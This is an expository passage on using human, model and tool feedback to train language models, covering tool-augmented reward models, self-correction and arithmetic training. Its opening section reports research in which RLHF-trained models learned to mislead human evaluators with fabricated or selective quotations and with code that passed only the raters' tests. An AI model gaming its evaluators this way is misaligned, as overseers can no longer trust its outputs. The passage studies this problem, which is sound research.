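People can miss an error even when they have the source in front of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, or $30 to $60 an hour. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had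 ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own inputs.

The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model built from human judgments of the same task and one with a reward model built from general chat preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest unit tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

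| Source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple unit tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the raters did worse than chance after training. The raters used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the programs after training than before, so they had not become careless. The trained question-answering model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and backed them with invented or selectively chosen quotations. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the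 raters' own tests but failed more thorough ones.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more correct and misled people far less often. The problem was therefore that the models had learned to exploit a reward that reproduced the raters' weaknesses, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

More money would help somewhat, because it would pay for more annotator time. Groups of three to five people working without a time limit produced the correct answers for the passages, so people can catch the errors. But having several people check each answer without a time limit would multiply the price per label, and Wen and colleagues consider this too expensive for large-scale training. They tested only small models on two tasks, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown. In *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, Cao, Lu and colleagues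 (2024) expect the problem to grow as models overtake typical annotators, because developers then need more expensive people to judge the answers, and even those people's judgments become less reliable.

Another way to help raters is to have the model supply its own evidence. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) searched the web and attached the passages it had used, so raters could check claims against them without doing their own research. Raters preferred the best version's answers to ones written by people using the same browser 56 percent of the time. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) had to support its answers with word-for-word quotations. Raters found its answers plausible and supported for 80 percent of a set of factual questions and 67 percent of a set that called for explanations. When it declined the third of questions it was least sure about, these figures rose to 90 and 80 percent.

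Word-for-word quotation rules out invented evidence, but a model can still pick a misleading passage or quote a source that is wrong. A rater who sees only the quotations can't easily notice what they leave out. Selective quotation caused trouble even for the readers in Wen and colleagues' study, who had the whole text.

### Problems that users notice and automated judges miss

This doesn't mean that programs should replace people altogether. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove a shared bias.

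Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, looked for such a bias in how automated judges treat corrections that users prompted. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult prompts and had Gemini 3 Flash make four flawed versions of each answer, every one with a different error, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial step. Gemini also wrote the complaint a user might make. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the 2,000 flawed answers, once with the complaint and once without. The researchers repeated the exercise with 1,000 real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer.

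They then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the two revisions. The last column below is limited to cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, so a good judge should always prefer that revision.

| Errors and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
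| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge could also declare a tie, so the other 66 percent may include ties as well as choices of the unfixed answer. The judge did worst on problems that the stronger reviser couldn't solve alone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think models struggle to recognize a correction they could not have made themselves. In a further test that supports this, Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions correctly 87.7 percent of the time on problems it could fix unaided, and 72.2 percent of the time on those it could fix only with feedback.

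The evidence about real users is weaker than the table suggests. A model wrote the complaints about planted errors, and it knew exactly what was wrong. For the real conversations, another model judged whether a revision had fixed the problem, and its agreement with a human check was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study also revised answers without training any model on the feedback. The judge compared answers without running code or searching the web, so a judge with tools might recognize more of the corrections.

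Complaints in ordinary conversations cost almost nothing to collect as feedback, but developers can't choose which properties users comment on. Users will notice immediately if their program crashes, but they are unlikely to notice an invented answer when they ask for a fact they don't know.

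## How a tool's output becomes feedback

A search engine could catch many of the invented answers that users miss. But it returns web pages, and finetuning needs a score, a comparison or a better answer to imitate, so developers have to convert the pages into one of these.

### The loop and its four uses

The model answers a prompt. A program, often a second language model, then extracts something checkable from the answer, such as a sum, a piece of code or a factual claim. A tool runs on it, and the result becomes either a score or a written critique.

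Suppose a model outputs 1,827,394 as the product of 4,729 and 386. A program extracts the two factors and the claimed product, and a calculator returns 1,825,394. The feedback can then be a score of 0 or a critique such as "The product is 1,825,394, not 1,827,394." Only the critique contains the right answer, which matters if the model would never have found it on its own.

Pan and colleagues divide the work among a language model that answers, a critic that produces the feedback and a refiner that repairs either the answer or the model. If the refiner repairs only the answer, the model is just as likely to make the same mistake next time.

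Now suppose the model answers the multiplication four times and gets it right once. Developers can use the calculator's results in four ways:

| Use | What happens to the answers | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Revising on the spot | The critique of a wrong answer goes into the prompt, and the model tries again | No |
| Filtering for supervised finetuning | The right answer becomes a training example, and the developers discard the others | Yes |
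| Building preference pairs | The right answer, paired with each wrong one, gives three comparisons for DPO | Yes |
| Rewarding online training | Under GRPO, the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58 | Yes |

Revision needs the tool every time a user asks a question, while the other methods need it only during training. After training, the model answers without the tool unless it has also learned to call it.

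If all four answers are wrong, the filter keeps nothing, there are no pairs to build and every advantage is zero. Revision can still succeed because the critique puts the right answer in the prompt. Developers can then train the model on the revised answer. This can teach it an answer it never gives on its own, which a reward can't do. Doing this for facts is risky, since Lin and colleagues found that training on better-informed biographies made a model invent more.

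In 2023, researchers used tools mainly to revise finished answers rather than to train models. Pan and colleagues' survey lists 16 representative methods that correct a model during training, and none took its feedback from an external program or knowledge source. At least a dozen of the methods that revise finished answers did. One obstacle to training was that researchers could not finetune large closed models such as GPT-4.

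### Revising answers with outside evidence

ChatGPT was closed in this way, so Peng, Galley and colleagues (2023), in *Check Your Facts and Try Again*, built a system called LLM-Augmenter around it. The system retrieves passages relevant to the user's question, adds them to the prompt and has ChatGPT draft a reply. It then computes the word overlap between the reply and the evidence, a measure called Knowledge F1. If the overlap is too low, the system adds a line to the prompt saying that the response is inconsistent with the knowledge, and ChatGPT writes another draft. This repeats until a draft passes.

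On customer service questions, better evidence raised ChatGPT's Knowledge F1 more than feedback did. The score was 31.3 for ChatGPT alone, 34.1 with retrieved evidence, and 37.4 with both retrieved evidence and feedback. With the passages that human annotators had used, it was 45.6 without feedback and 52.8 with it.

Word overlap is a crude measure of accuracy, since a reply that copies a passage but adds "not" can score almost the same as an exact copy. In a human evaluation of 948 examples, crowdworkers found LLM-Augmenter's reply more useful 45 percent of the time and ChatGPT's 34 percent of the time. But agreement among the crowdworkers was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate test, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model that chose the system's next action, with Knowledge F1 as the reward, but they never changed ChatGPT's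 weights.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to several tools. To check a factual answer, the model writes Google queries, reads an extract from the top result and describes what is wrong. For a math problem, it writes a Python program, and the interpreter returns a result or an error message. For offensive text, a classifier called Perspective API returns toxicity scores. The model then rewrites its answer with the critique in the prompt, up to three times for factual questions and four times for the other tasks.

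In a repeat of the procedure without the tool, the model had to criticize its answers unaided. The table shows ChatGPT's results. F1 here measures word overlap with a reference answer, and the last row gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Task | First answer | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ, factual questions (F1) | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
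| TriviaQA, factual questions (F1) | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine facts (F1) | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K, school math (correct) | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| TabMWP, math with tables (correct) | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| Prompts leading to toxic text | 19.2% | 22.3% | 4.0% |

Search accounted for most of the gain on factual questions. In math, most of the gain came from simply trying again. One likely reason is that the first answers were already programs, so the interpreter had done the arithmetic before any revision began. On another set of math problems, the score of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, fell from 84.0 to 80.7 percent with or without the interpreter's feedback. The classifier that supplied the toxicity feedback also gave the final score, so the large drop in toxicity is partly circular.

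Revision can also make correct answers wrong. When the researchers used the answer key to restrict revision to wrong answers, ChatGPT scored 83.9 percent on GSM8K, and revision raised its score by twice as much as it did without the key.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* that, for comparisons like these to be fair, a model that may search when it corrects an answer should also be allowed to search when it writes the first one. Gou and colleagues did test a method that searches while writing its first answer, ReAct, with the same search tool. It scored 64.8, 69.8 and 50.2 on the three sets of factual questions, below the revised answers on each, so checking afterwards added something that searching first did not.

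### Can models find their own mistakes?

One reason to use tools for revision is that models don't reliably review their own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this by having four models answer a question, criticize the answer and then answer again. On GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. Llama 2 70B fell from 62.0 to 36.5 percent after two rounds. No model ended above its starting accuracy on any of the tests. The samples were small, though, and GPT-4's first drop was eight questions out of 200.

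Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting gains from self-correction had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5 percent. Information about whether an answer is right was therefore enough to turn a loss in accuracy into a gain, and a verifier can provide it.

Huang and colleagues also argue that revision should be compared with other uses of the same computing power. On GSM8K, several copies of a model that debated, using nine responses in total, scored 83.0 percent, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2 percent. In a similar comparison on factual questions, the answers ChatGPT revised using CRITIC scored between 0.4 and 9.5 points higher than a vote over ten samples.

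By mid-2024, Kamoi and colleagues had found no study in which prompting alone produced reliable self-correction on general tasks. Self-correction worked with reliable external feedback, with large-scale finetuning, and on a few tasks that are unusually easy to check.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finetuned a model to correct its own answers to competition math problems. Before training, the model changed 15.8 percent of its right answers to wrong ones on a second attempt and corrected 9.5 percent of its wrong answers. After training, those rates were 1.4 percent and 14.5 percent, and the second attempt raised accuracy by 4.4 points.

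Newer models correct themselves better even without special training. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested models from four companies, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One task was to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds, which is hard to solve but easy to check. When the models reviewed their answers, they removed about two-thirds of their errors on average and changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1 percent of problems. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, the models gained 1 to 7 points from review. Only two of these gains were statistically significant, and the models changed right answers to wrong ones on 6 to 9 percent of the questions.

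The negative result of 2023 therefore no longer holds in general. But the models correct themselves best on problems where a short program could check the answer exactly. A model that has learned a false birthplace can reread its answer many times without finding the error, and outside evidence is most useful for errors of this kind.

### Filtering training text with tools

Meta's *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tool's output to select training examples. The aim was to teach GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, when to call a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. The researchers prompted GPT-J to insert tool calls throughout ordinary web text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. For example, in the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", a useful call divides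 400 by 1,400 just before "29%".

The rule is to keep a call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

Here L⁺ is the model's loss on the following text when given the call and its result. L⁻ is the smaller of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result. Comparing against the call without its result prevents the tool from getting credit for information already in the query.

The loss is a weighted average of −log p over the next five tokens, with weights of 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15, so the result has to help predict the text that comes right after it. With τ set to 1, the result must make those tokens at least about 2.7 times as probable, by weighted geometric mean. A question about the length of the Nile, inserted just before the figure for its length, lowered the loss by 2.08, which means the tokens became about eight times as probable.

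At that threshold, 60,974 examples with Wikipedia searches remained but only 994 with calculator calls, so the researchers chose a separate threshold for each tool. They then finetuned GPT-J on the remaining examples with the usual next-token prediction objective.

Toolformer raised accuracy on ASDiv, a set of math word problems, from 7.5 to 40.4 percent, while GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger, scored 14.0. With tool calls switched off, Toolformer scored 14.8, so most of its gain came from using the calculator. The gain on TriviaQA was smaller, from 43.9 to 48.8 percent, and GPT-3 scored 65.9. Schick and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to a simple search engine and the model's inability to rephrase a failed query.

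The rule treats the original text as correct. If a web page gives an outdated figure, a search result with the new figure makes the old one harder to predict, so the rule rejects the search call. The rule can also favor irrelevant results. A search inserted into the slogan "Catch this fast train to success!" returned a passage about a hit single from 1971 and still lowered the loss by 0.92.

### Reward models that call tools

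Toolformer's rule judges tool calls and not the model's answers. To reward answers in ordinary RLHF, the reward model itself needs access to the tools. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, built such a reward model, Themis, on Vicuna-7B. It scores a response in five stages:

1. **Thought:** it writes down whether it needs a tool, and why.
2. **Action:** it writes the call, such as a weather lookup for New York on June 24, 2023.
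3. **Observation:** the tool's result enters the context. Themis can repeat these three stages with other tools.
4. **Rationale:** it compares the response with what the tools returned.
5. **Reward:** a final layer converts all of this into a single number.

The training loss combines the ordinary comparison of scores with next-token training on the text of the other stages:

loss = ranking loss + Σ (loss on thoughts and calls + β · loss on observations) + ω · loss on rationale

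The ranking loss is the same as for an ordinary reward model. The sum runs over the tool calls, and β and ω are each either 0 or 1. The training set had 13,604 pairs, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4 wrote the thoughts, calls and rationales, and it also wrote wrong answers for questions that had only a right one.

The table shows how often each reward model gave the right answer the higher score, after training on all the tools together.

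| Tool the question calls for | Ordinary reward model | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 84.0% | 100% |
| Calculator | 94.2% | 98.1% |
| Weather service | 83.5% | 100% |
| Code interpreter | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| Translator | 33.7% | 90.9% |
| Wikipedia | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Google search | 72.4% | 64.9% |
| Several tools in sequence | 81.3% | 99.3% |
| **All questions** | **75.6%** | **93.3%** |

Translation accounts for much of the difference. On the other seven kinds of question, the unweighted average rose from 85.2 to 93.6 percent. Wikipedia barely helped, and Google search made the scores worse. But when Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each tool, the one with Google search scored 76.1 percent, compared with 65.1 percent for an ordinary reward model trained on the same questions. They suggest that the varied sources of those questions, especially Reddit, made the mixed training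 harder.

The researchers also tested whether Themis uses what the tools return by changing the results. For example, they changed the weather from "Sunny" to "Raining", which made the previously right answer wrong. The accuracy of Themis fell only slightly, so it follows its tools closely, and a faulty tool would mislead it.

Themis then provided the reward in PPO training. On 200 test prompts, people preferred the resulting model to one trained with an ordinary reward model in all four domains tested. Its win rate averaged 32 percent, which can still be a lead because evaluators could also declare ties.

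### Combining tool checks with preference scores

Themis produces a single score, which hides how much of it depends on the tool. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, keep the parts separate:

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ w_i · a_i(x, y)

The first term is the score from an ordinary preference model, and each a_i is the result of one check. A language model called the router reads the prompt and decides which checks to include. In the experiments, λ and all the weights were 1. Suppose one response leads by 0.3 on the preference score but exceeds a word limit. It gets 0 on the length check while the other response gets 1, so it loses by 0.7 overall.

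RewardAgent checks responses in two ways. For requirements that code can test, such as length, format and keywords, a language model writes a Python script for each one, and an interpreter runs it. For facts, to save searches, a language model looks only for claims on which two responses differ, then gathers evidence from Google or its own parametric knowledge.

The researchers tested how often the system picked the better of two responses. The code check helped most on pairs where the worse response broke only one requirement. On those pairs, accuracy was 59.5 percent for the preference model alone and 78.0 percent for RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini.

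The fact check also helped, but using a search engine for it mostly did not. Removing the fact check lowered accuracy from 73.1 to 54.0 percent on chat questions from RM-Bench, a test of reward models. On knowledge questions from another test, JudgeBench, RewardAgent scored 68.2 percent when it checked facts against GPT-4o mini's own knowledge and 60.7 percent when it used Google, which may have returned irrelevant results. With the weaker Llama 3 8B, search raised the JudgeBench score from 52.9 to 55.2 percent but lowered the scores on RM-Bench. Much of the benefit therefore came from making a model compare specific claims, which it can do without a tool.

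Reinforcement learning can also teach judges when to run code. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents TIR-Judge, whose 8-billion-parameter version reached 96 percent of Claude Opus 4's performance at ranking lists of responses. Across seven benchmarks, TIR-Judge beat strong judges that reason only in text by up to 6.4 percent when scoring single responses and up to 7.7 percent when comparing pairs. Its developers had not yet used it to train another model, so its effect in training was unknown.

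### From revised answers to training data

FENCE, an evaluator of factual claims, helps with three of the four uses. Given a claim and a source document, it writes a critique and labels the claim supported, contradictory or unverified. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built it by finetuning Llama 3 8B on public datasets of human judgments, as described in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*. They added critiques written by a larger model and extra documents from Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph. They kept the extra documents only if, when given them, the larger model reached the same verdict as the human annotators.

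Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and false claims, was 71.8 percent with the original data, 73.7 percent with critiques added, and 74.7 percent with both critiques and the extra documents. The tools added only one percentage point, but the test supplied a document with every claim, so it could not measure the benefit of finding evidence.

The researchers then used FENCE to train a separate copy of Llama 3 8B to write biographies. The model drafted several biographies of each person, and FENCE checked every claim against documents from the three tools. For each claim that failed, the researchers asked the model whether the claim was true, without showing it any evidence. They had it delete the claim if it answered "unknown" and correct it otherwise. They finetuned the model on the drafts and revisions with the highest share of factual claims, then ran DPO with those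 as the chosen responses and lower-scoring ones as the rejected.

Factual precision rose from 51.0 to 65.4 percent on 100 test prompts. True claims per biography rose from 17.8 to 20.4, and errors fell from 17.2 to 10.8. The model wrote less about obscure people and more about famous ones. Deleting unfamiliar claims was meant to avoid the problem that Lin and colleagues had found, but correcting every false claim instead gave a precision only slightly lower, at 64.4 percent. The evaluation used the same three tools as the training, so errors in those tools could inflate the result.

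### What tools can check

A tool can give a definite answer about some properties, but for others it can provide only evidence that a model or a person has to interpret.

| Property | Tool | What the tool leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Calculator | Whether the problem called for that calculation |
| Behavior of a program | Interpreter with unit tests | Inputs that the tests leave out |
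| Length, format, required words | Short script | Whether the text is any good |
| Validity of a formal proof | Proof checker | Whether the formal statement matches the question |
| Existence of a cited article | Library database | Whether the article supports the claim |
| Truth of a factual claim | Search engine and a model that reads the results | Claims that sources omit or get wrong |

Tact, relevance, clarity and humor have no such tool. A program can count the words in a condolence letter but can't measure whether the letter would comfort its recipient. Developers can train a model to score relevance, as Wu and colleagues did, but it learns from human labels and can repeat the annotators' mistakes. Perspective API can also misjudge a text, because the percentage it returns is a classifier's estimate rather than a measurement. Both can be called tools, but neither is as reliable as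 a calculator.

Access to tools also helps little with ordinary preferences. On 150 comparisons from a general dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, Themis chose the preferred response 55 percent of the time without further training, barely better than chance. After training on 500 more examples, it reached 70 percent, compared with 66 percent for an ordinary reward model.

This is a reason to keep the preference score in RewardAgent's formula. With λ at zero, the reward would come only from the checks, which don't measure tact. But the preference score also includes the raters' preference for assertive answers, so the fact check needs enough weight to outweigh it. If the router doesn't select the fact check for a prompt, accuracy on that prompt depends on the preference score alone.

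## Arithmetic: feedback from calculation and code execution

Tool feedback can't fix every cause of wrong arithmetic, although arithmetic should be the easiest failure for it to fix because a calculator can check whether an answer is right. The calculator checks only the answer, and some errors come from parts of the model that finetuning doesn't change.

### Why models get sums wrong

Language models' trouble with arithmetic starts with tokenization, which splits text into the pieces the network processes. Many tokenizers cut long numbers into pieces of up to three digits, starting from the left, so 4729 becomes 472 and 9, while 386 stays whole. The network has to learn from examples which digits each piece contains and what they are worth. A piece's value also depends on how many digits follow it, so 472 is worth ten times as much in 4729 as it is on its own.

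Multiplication also makes each digit of the answer depend on distant digits of the problem. Count the digits of each number from the right, starting at 0, and call the digits of the two factors a_i and b_j. The digits c_k of the product are then

s_k = Σ a_i · b_j, over all pairs with i + j = k

c_k = (s_k + r_(k−1)) mod 10

r_k = (s_k + r_(k−1)) / 10, rounded down

where r_k is the carry into the next column, and the first column has no carry coming in. For 37 × 48, the units column is 7 × 8 = 56, which gives a 6 and carries 5. The tens column is 3 × 8 + 7 × 4 + 5 = 57, which gives a 7 and carries 5. The hundreds column is 3 × 4 + 5 = 17, which gives a 7 and carries 1. The product is 1,776. A model that writes it in the usual order has to produce the leading 1 first, although that 1 is the last carry.

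The network's computation is also limited, because it runs through the same number of layers for each token it writes, however large the numbers are. Long multiplication takes 4 single-digit products for two 2-digit numbers and 400 for two 20-digit numbers.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) removed some of these difficulties to find out which of them matters. They gave every digit its own token, wrote all numbers with the units first, and trained a two-layer network on 80,800 examples of multiplying two 4-digit numbers. The network got about 81 percent of the digits right but only about 1 percent of the whole answers. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, later learned the third-lowest, and never learned the other four. A network with 12 layers did no better.

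The same two-layer network reached 100 percent when the training text began with worked steps, which the researchers gradually removed until only the problem and the answer remained. They found that the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored their products at earlier tokens, where the second layer collected them. Two layers are therefore enough for numbers of this size, and ordinary training got stuck before it found the solution. Training the network to also predict the running sum s_k + r_(k−1) at each digit gave 99 percent accuracy without any worked steps.

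*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to the notation instead. If the digit products form a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication depends only on neighboring cells, and a model with 321 parameters can do the multiplication. A language model can't use this layout because it reads and writes a single line of tokens.

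Finetuning on feedback normally doesn't change the tokenizer or the number of layers, but it can change what the model writes. To multiply 37 × 48, the model can first write 37 × 40 = 1,480 and 37 × 8 = 296. Each token then depends on fewer digits, and every extra token adds another pass through the network. The model can also write a call to a calculator. Rewarding final answers is unlikely to teach it to multiply without written steps or a calculator. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training failed even though it supplied the complete correct answer to every problem, which is much more information than "right" or "wrong".

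### One training step

Suppose the policy answers "What is 37 × 48?" eight times, and three answers end in 1,776. A program extracts the final number from each answer, compares it with the calculator's result and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484, so GRPO assigns these advantages:

right answers: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29

wrong answers: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77

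The reward depends only on the final number, but every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the model can learn to write out steps. Suppose the three right answers and one wrong answer included partial products, while the other four gave a number immediately. The advantages of the answers with steps add up to 3 × 1.29 − 0.77 = +3.10, and those of the answers without steps add up to −3.10, so the update makes steps more likely. It also penalizes the correct steps in the answer that went wrong at the end, but this matters less over many problems, as long as steps help more often than they hurt.

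If only one of the eight answers is right, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. As before, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong gives no training signal. When each answer has a probability p of being right, the probability of such a group is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is about 2 percent when p is 0.375, but 92 percent when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Problems that are much too hard or too easy therefore waste most of the computation used on them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, describes a training system that filters out groups with no training signal.

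### Using a tool to grade answers

In this example the calculator only grades the answers, and the finished model multiplies without it.

Gupta and Joshi write that RLVR, the approach behind Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1, now underlies most open reasoning models. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues show how much RLVR's effect on arithmetic depends on the model it starts from. They took published checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout the training of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and trained them for 500 more steps on newly generated arithmetic word problems, rewarding each right answer.

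The reward worked only when the model had learned enough in pretraining. A checkpoint from early in pretraining gained 0.4 points on average. One from the end of pretraining started at only 2.5 percent accuracy and gained 79.5 points, with individual runs ending between 61.5 and 90.5 percent. Starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference, since two checkpoints that both started at 3.5 percent reached 8.5 and 55 percent in their best runs.

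Unit tests are the usual grader for code. Mao and colleagues also tried rewarding correct programs on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. These rewards became effective only in mid-training, the stage after pretraining in which OLMo-2's developers used a smaller selection of high-quality and task-focused text. The timing varied widely between tasks. After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, training with correct rewards brought the model to 97.5 percent on looking up invented facts, but only 8.5 percent on arithmetic.

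Answer checkers and unit tests don't verify factual claims, and both make mistakes. An answer checker may reject a right answer in an unexpected format, and unit tests may miss a bug.

### Teaching a model to call a tool

An early method, TRICE, tried to teach models when to use a tool as well as how. Qiao, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Making Language Models Better Tool Learners with Execution Feedback*, first had a model answer each question unaided. If the answer was right, the training example contained only the answer. If it was wrong, ChatGPT wrote a suitable tool call, and that became the example. After imitating these examples, the model trained on five candidate responses per question, four of them from other models, which the researchers ranked in this order:

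1. right answer, with a tool used only if the example used one
2. right answer, but the wrong choice about using a tool
3. wrong answer, but the right choice about using a tool
4. wrong answer and wrong choice

The loss penalized the model whenever it gave a lower-ranked response a higher probability than a higher-ranked one. Qiao and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but they collected the responses before training, so the method is closer to DPO than to GRPO. The table shows the results for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, on three sets of math word problems.

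| Training | ASDiv | SVAMP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, three examples in the prompt | 56.1% | 35.5% | 6.9% |
| Answering without a calculator | 52.3% | 38.5% | 8.1% |
| Always calling the calculator | 69.4% | 48.0% | 15.8% |
| TRICE, separately for each task | 72.6% | 49.0% | 16.6% |
| TRICE, with other tasks and tools mixed in | 81.2% | 60.5% | 21.8% |

Most of the gain came from having a calculator. Learning when to call it added only 0.8 to 3.2 points, while training on several tasks together added more. The model relied on tools too much after the imitation stage, but the ranking stage reduced their use on most tasks. Even the best version solved about a fifth of the GSM8K problems, probably because a calculator doesn't help in choosing the right calculation for a word problem.

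Newer methods, known as tool-integrated reasoning, let the model write Python code in the middle of its reasoning, run it and continue from the output. Reinforcement learning updates the model only on the tokens it wrote, so it isn't trained to predict the interpreter's output. Some systems, such as ToRL, start reinforcement learning immediately, while others, such as ReTool, first have the model imitate example solutions. *E3-TIR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares both approaches with its own method, which starts some attempts partway through an expert's solution, at points where the model is least certain how to continue. The method stops using the expert's solution on problems where the model's own best attempt does as well.

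| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.1% | 9.2% | 46.6% | 1.6% |
| Imitation only | 71.3% | 14.1% | 59.3% | 11.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 76.8% | 27.1% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 77.4% | 23.3% | 64.0% | 12.5% |
| E3-TIR | 80.4% | 29.3% | 65.2% | 20.0% |

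Both models improved with practice using the interpreter. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, Qwen gained far more from reinforcement learning than from imitation. But Guo and colleagues also found that models that started with reinforcement learning often came to rely on the tool at the expense of reasoning.

A direct way to address this is to reward good tool use. Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHER*, converted the solutions in GSM8K's training set into sequences of actions such as planning, calling a calculator and answering. Small models first imitated these sequences and then trained with GRPO on the following reward:

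reward = 2.0 · answer + 1.0 · tool + 0.5 · process + 0.25 · alignment − length penalty

The answer score is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The process score covers things like correct format and a checking step, and the alignment score measures similarity to the reference solution. If the reference solution uses the calculator, the tool score is

0.2 · (1 if the model makes a call) + 0.2 · (share of calls with a recorded result) + 0.6 · (share of calls whose recorded result matches the calculator's)

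Otherwise the score is 1 if the model makes no calls and 0.8 if it makes any. Suppose a problem needs 37 × 48, and the model makes one valid call and one malformed call that returns an error message. Both calls have a recorded result but only one matches, so the score is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer gets at most 1.75 and a right one at least 2 before the length penalty, so good tool use can't make up for a wrong answer.

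The tool score has two weaknesses. A model that chooses the wrong calculation, such as 37 × 84, still gets full credit for the call because its result matches the calculator's. Only the answer score penalizes the mistake. The tool score also treats a call as necessary if the reference solution used a calculator, whereas TRICE based this on whether the particular model could manage without one. A strong model therefore loses credit for working out 6 × 7 without a calculator if the reference solution used one.

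Dixit and colleagues tested the parts of the reward on GSM8K with Falcon-H1R-7B, a small reasoning model.

| Version | Accuracy | Average tool score |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 77.4% | 0.00 |
| After imitation | 79.1% | 0.46 |
| GRPO with the answer score only | 82.4% | 0.55 |
| GRPO with everything except the tool score | 81.7% | 0.51 |
| GRPO with the full reward | 86.0% | 0.76 |

Leaving out the tool score lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, or about 56 of the 1,319 test questions, more than leaving out any other part they tested. This is fairly direct evidence that feedback on the tool calls helped beyond what feedback on the answers achieved.

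Across five models and eight tests, ARCHER scored 5.5 points higher on average than the best competing method that uses tools. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the average lead was 9 points. For two other models that had been specially trained in reasoning, the lead on MATH-500 was less than half a point, although both already scored above 93 percent there.

### Random rewards

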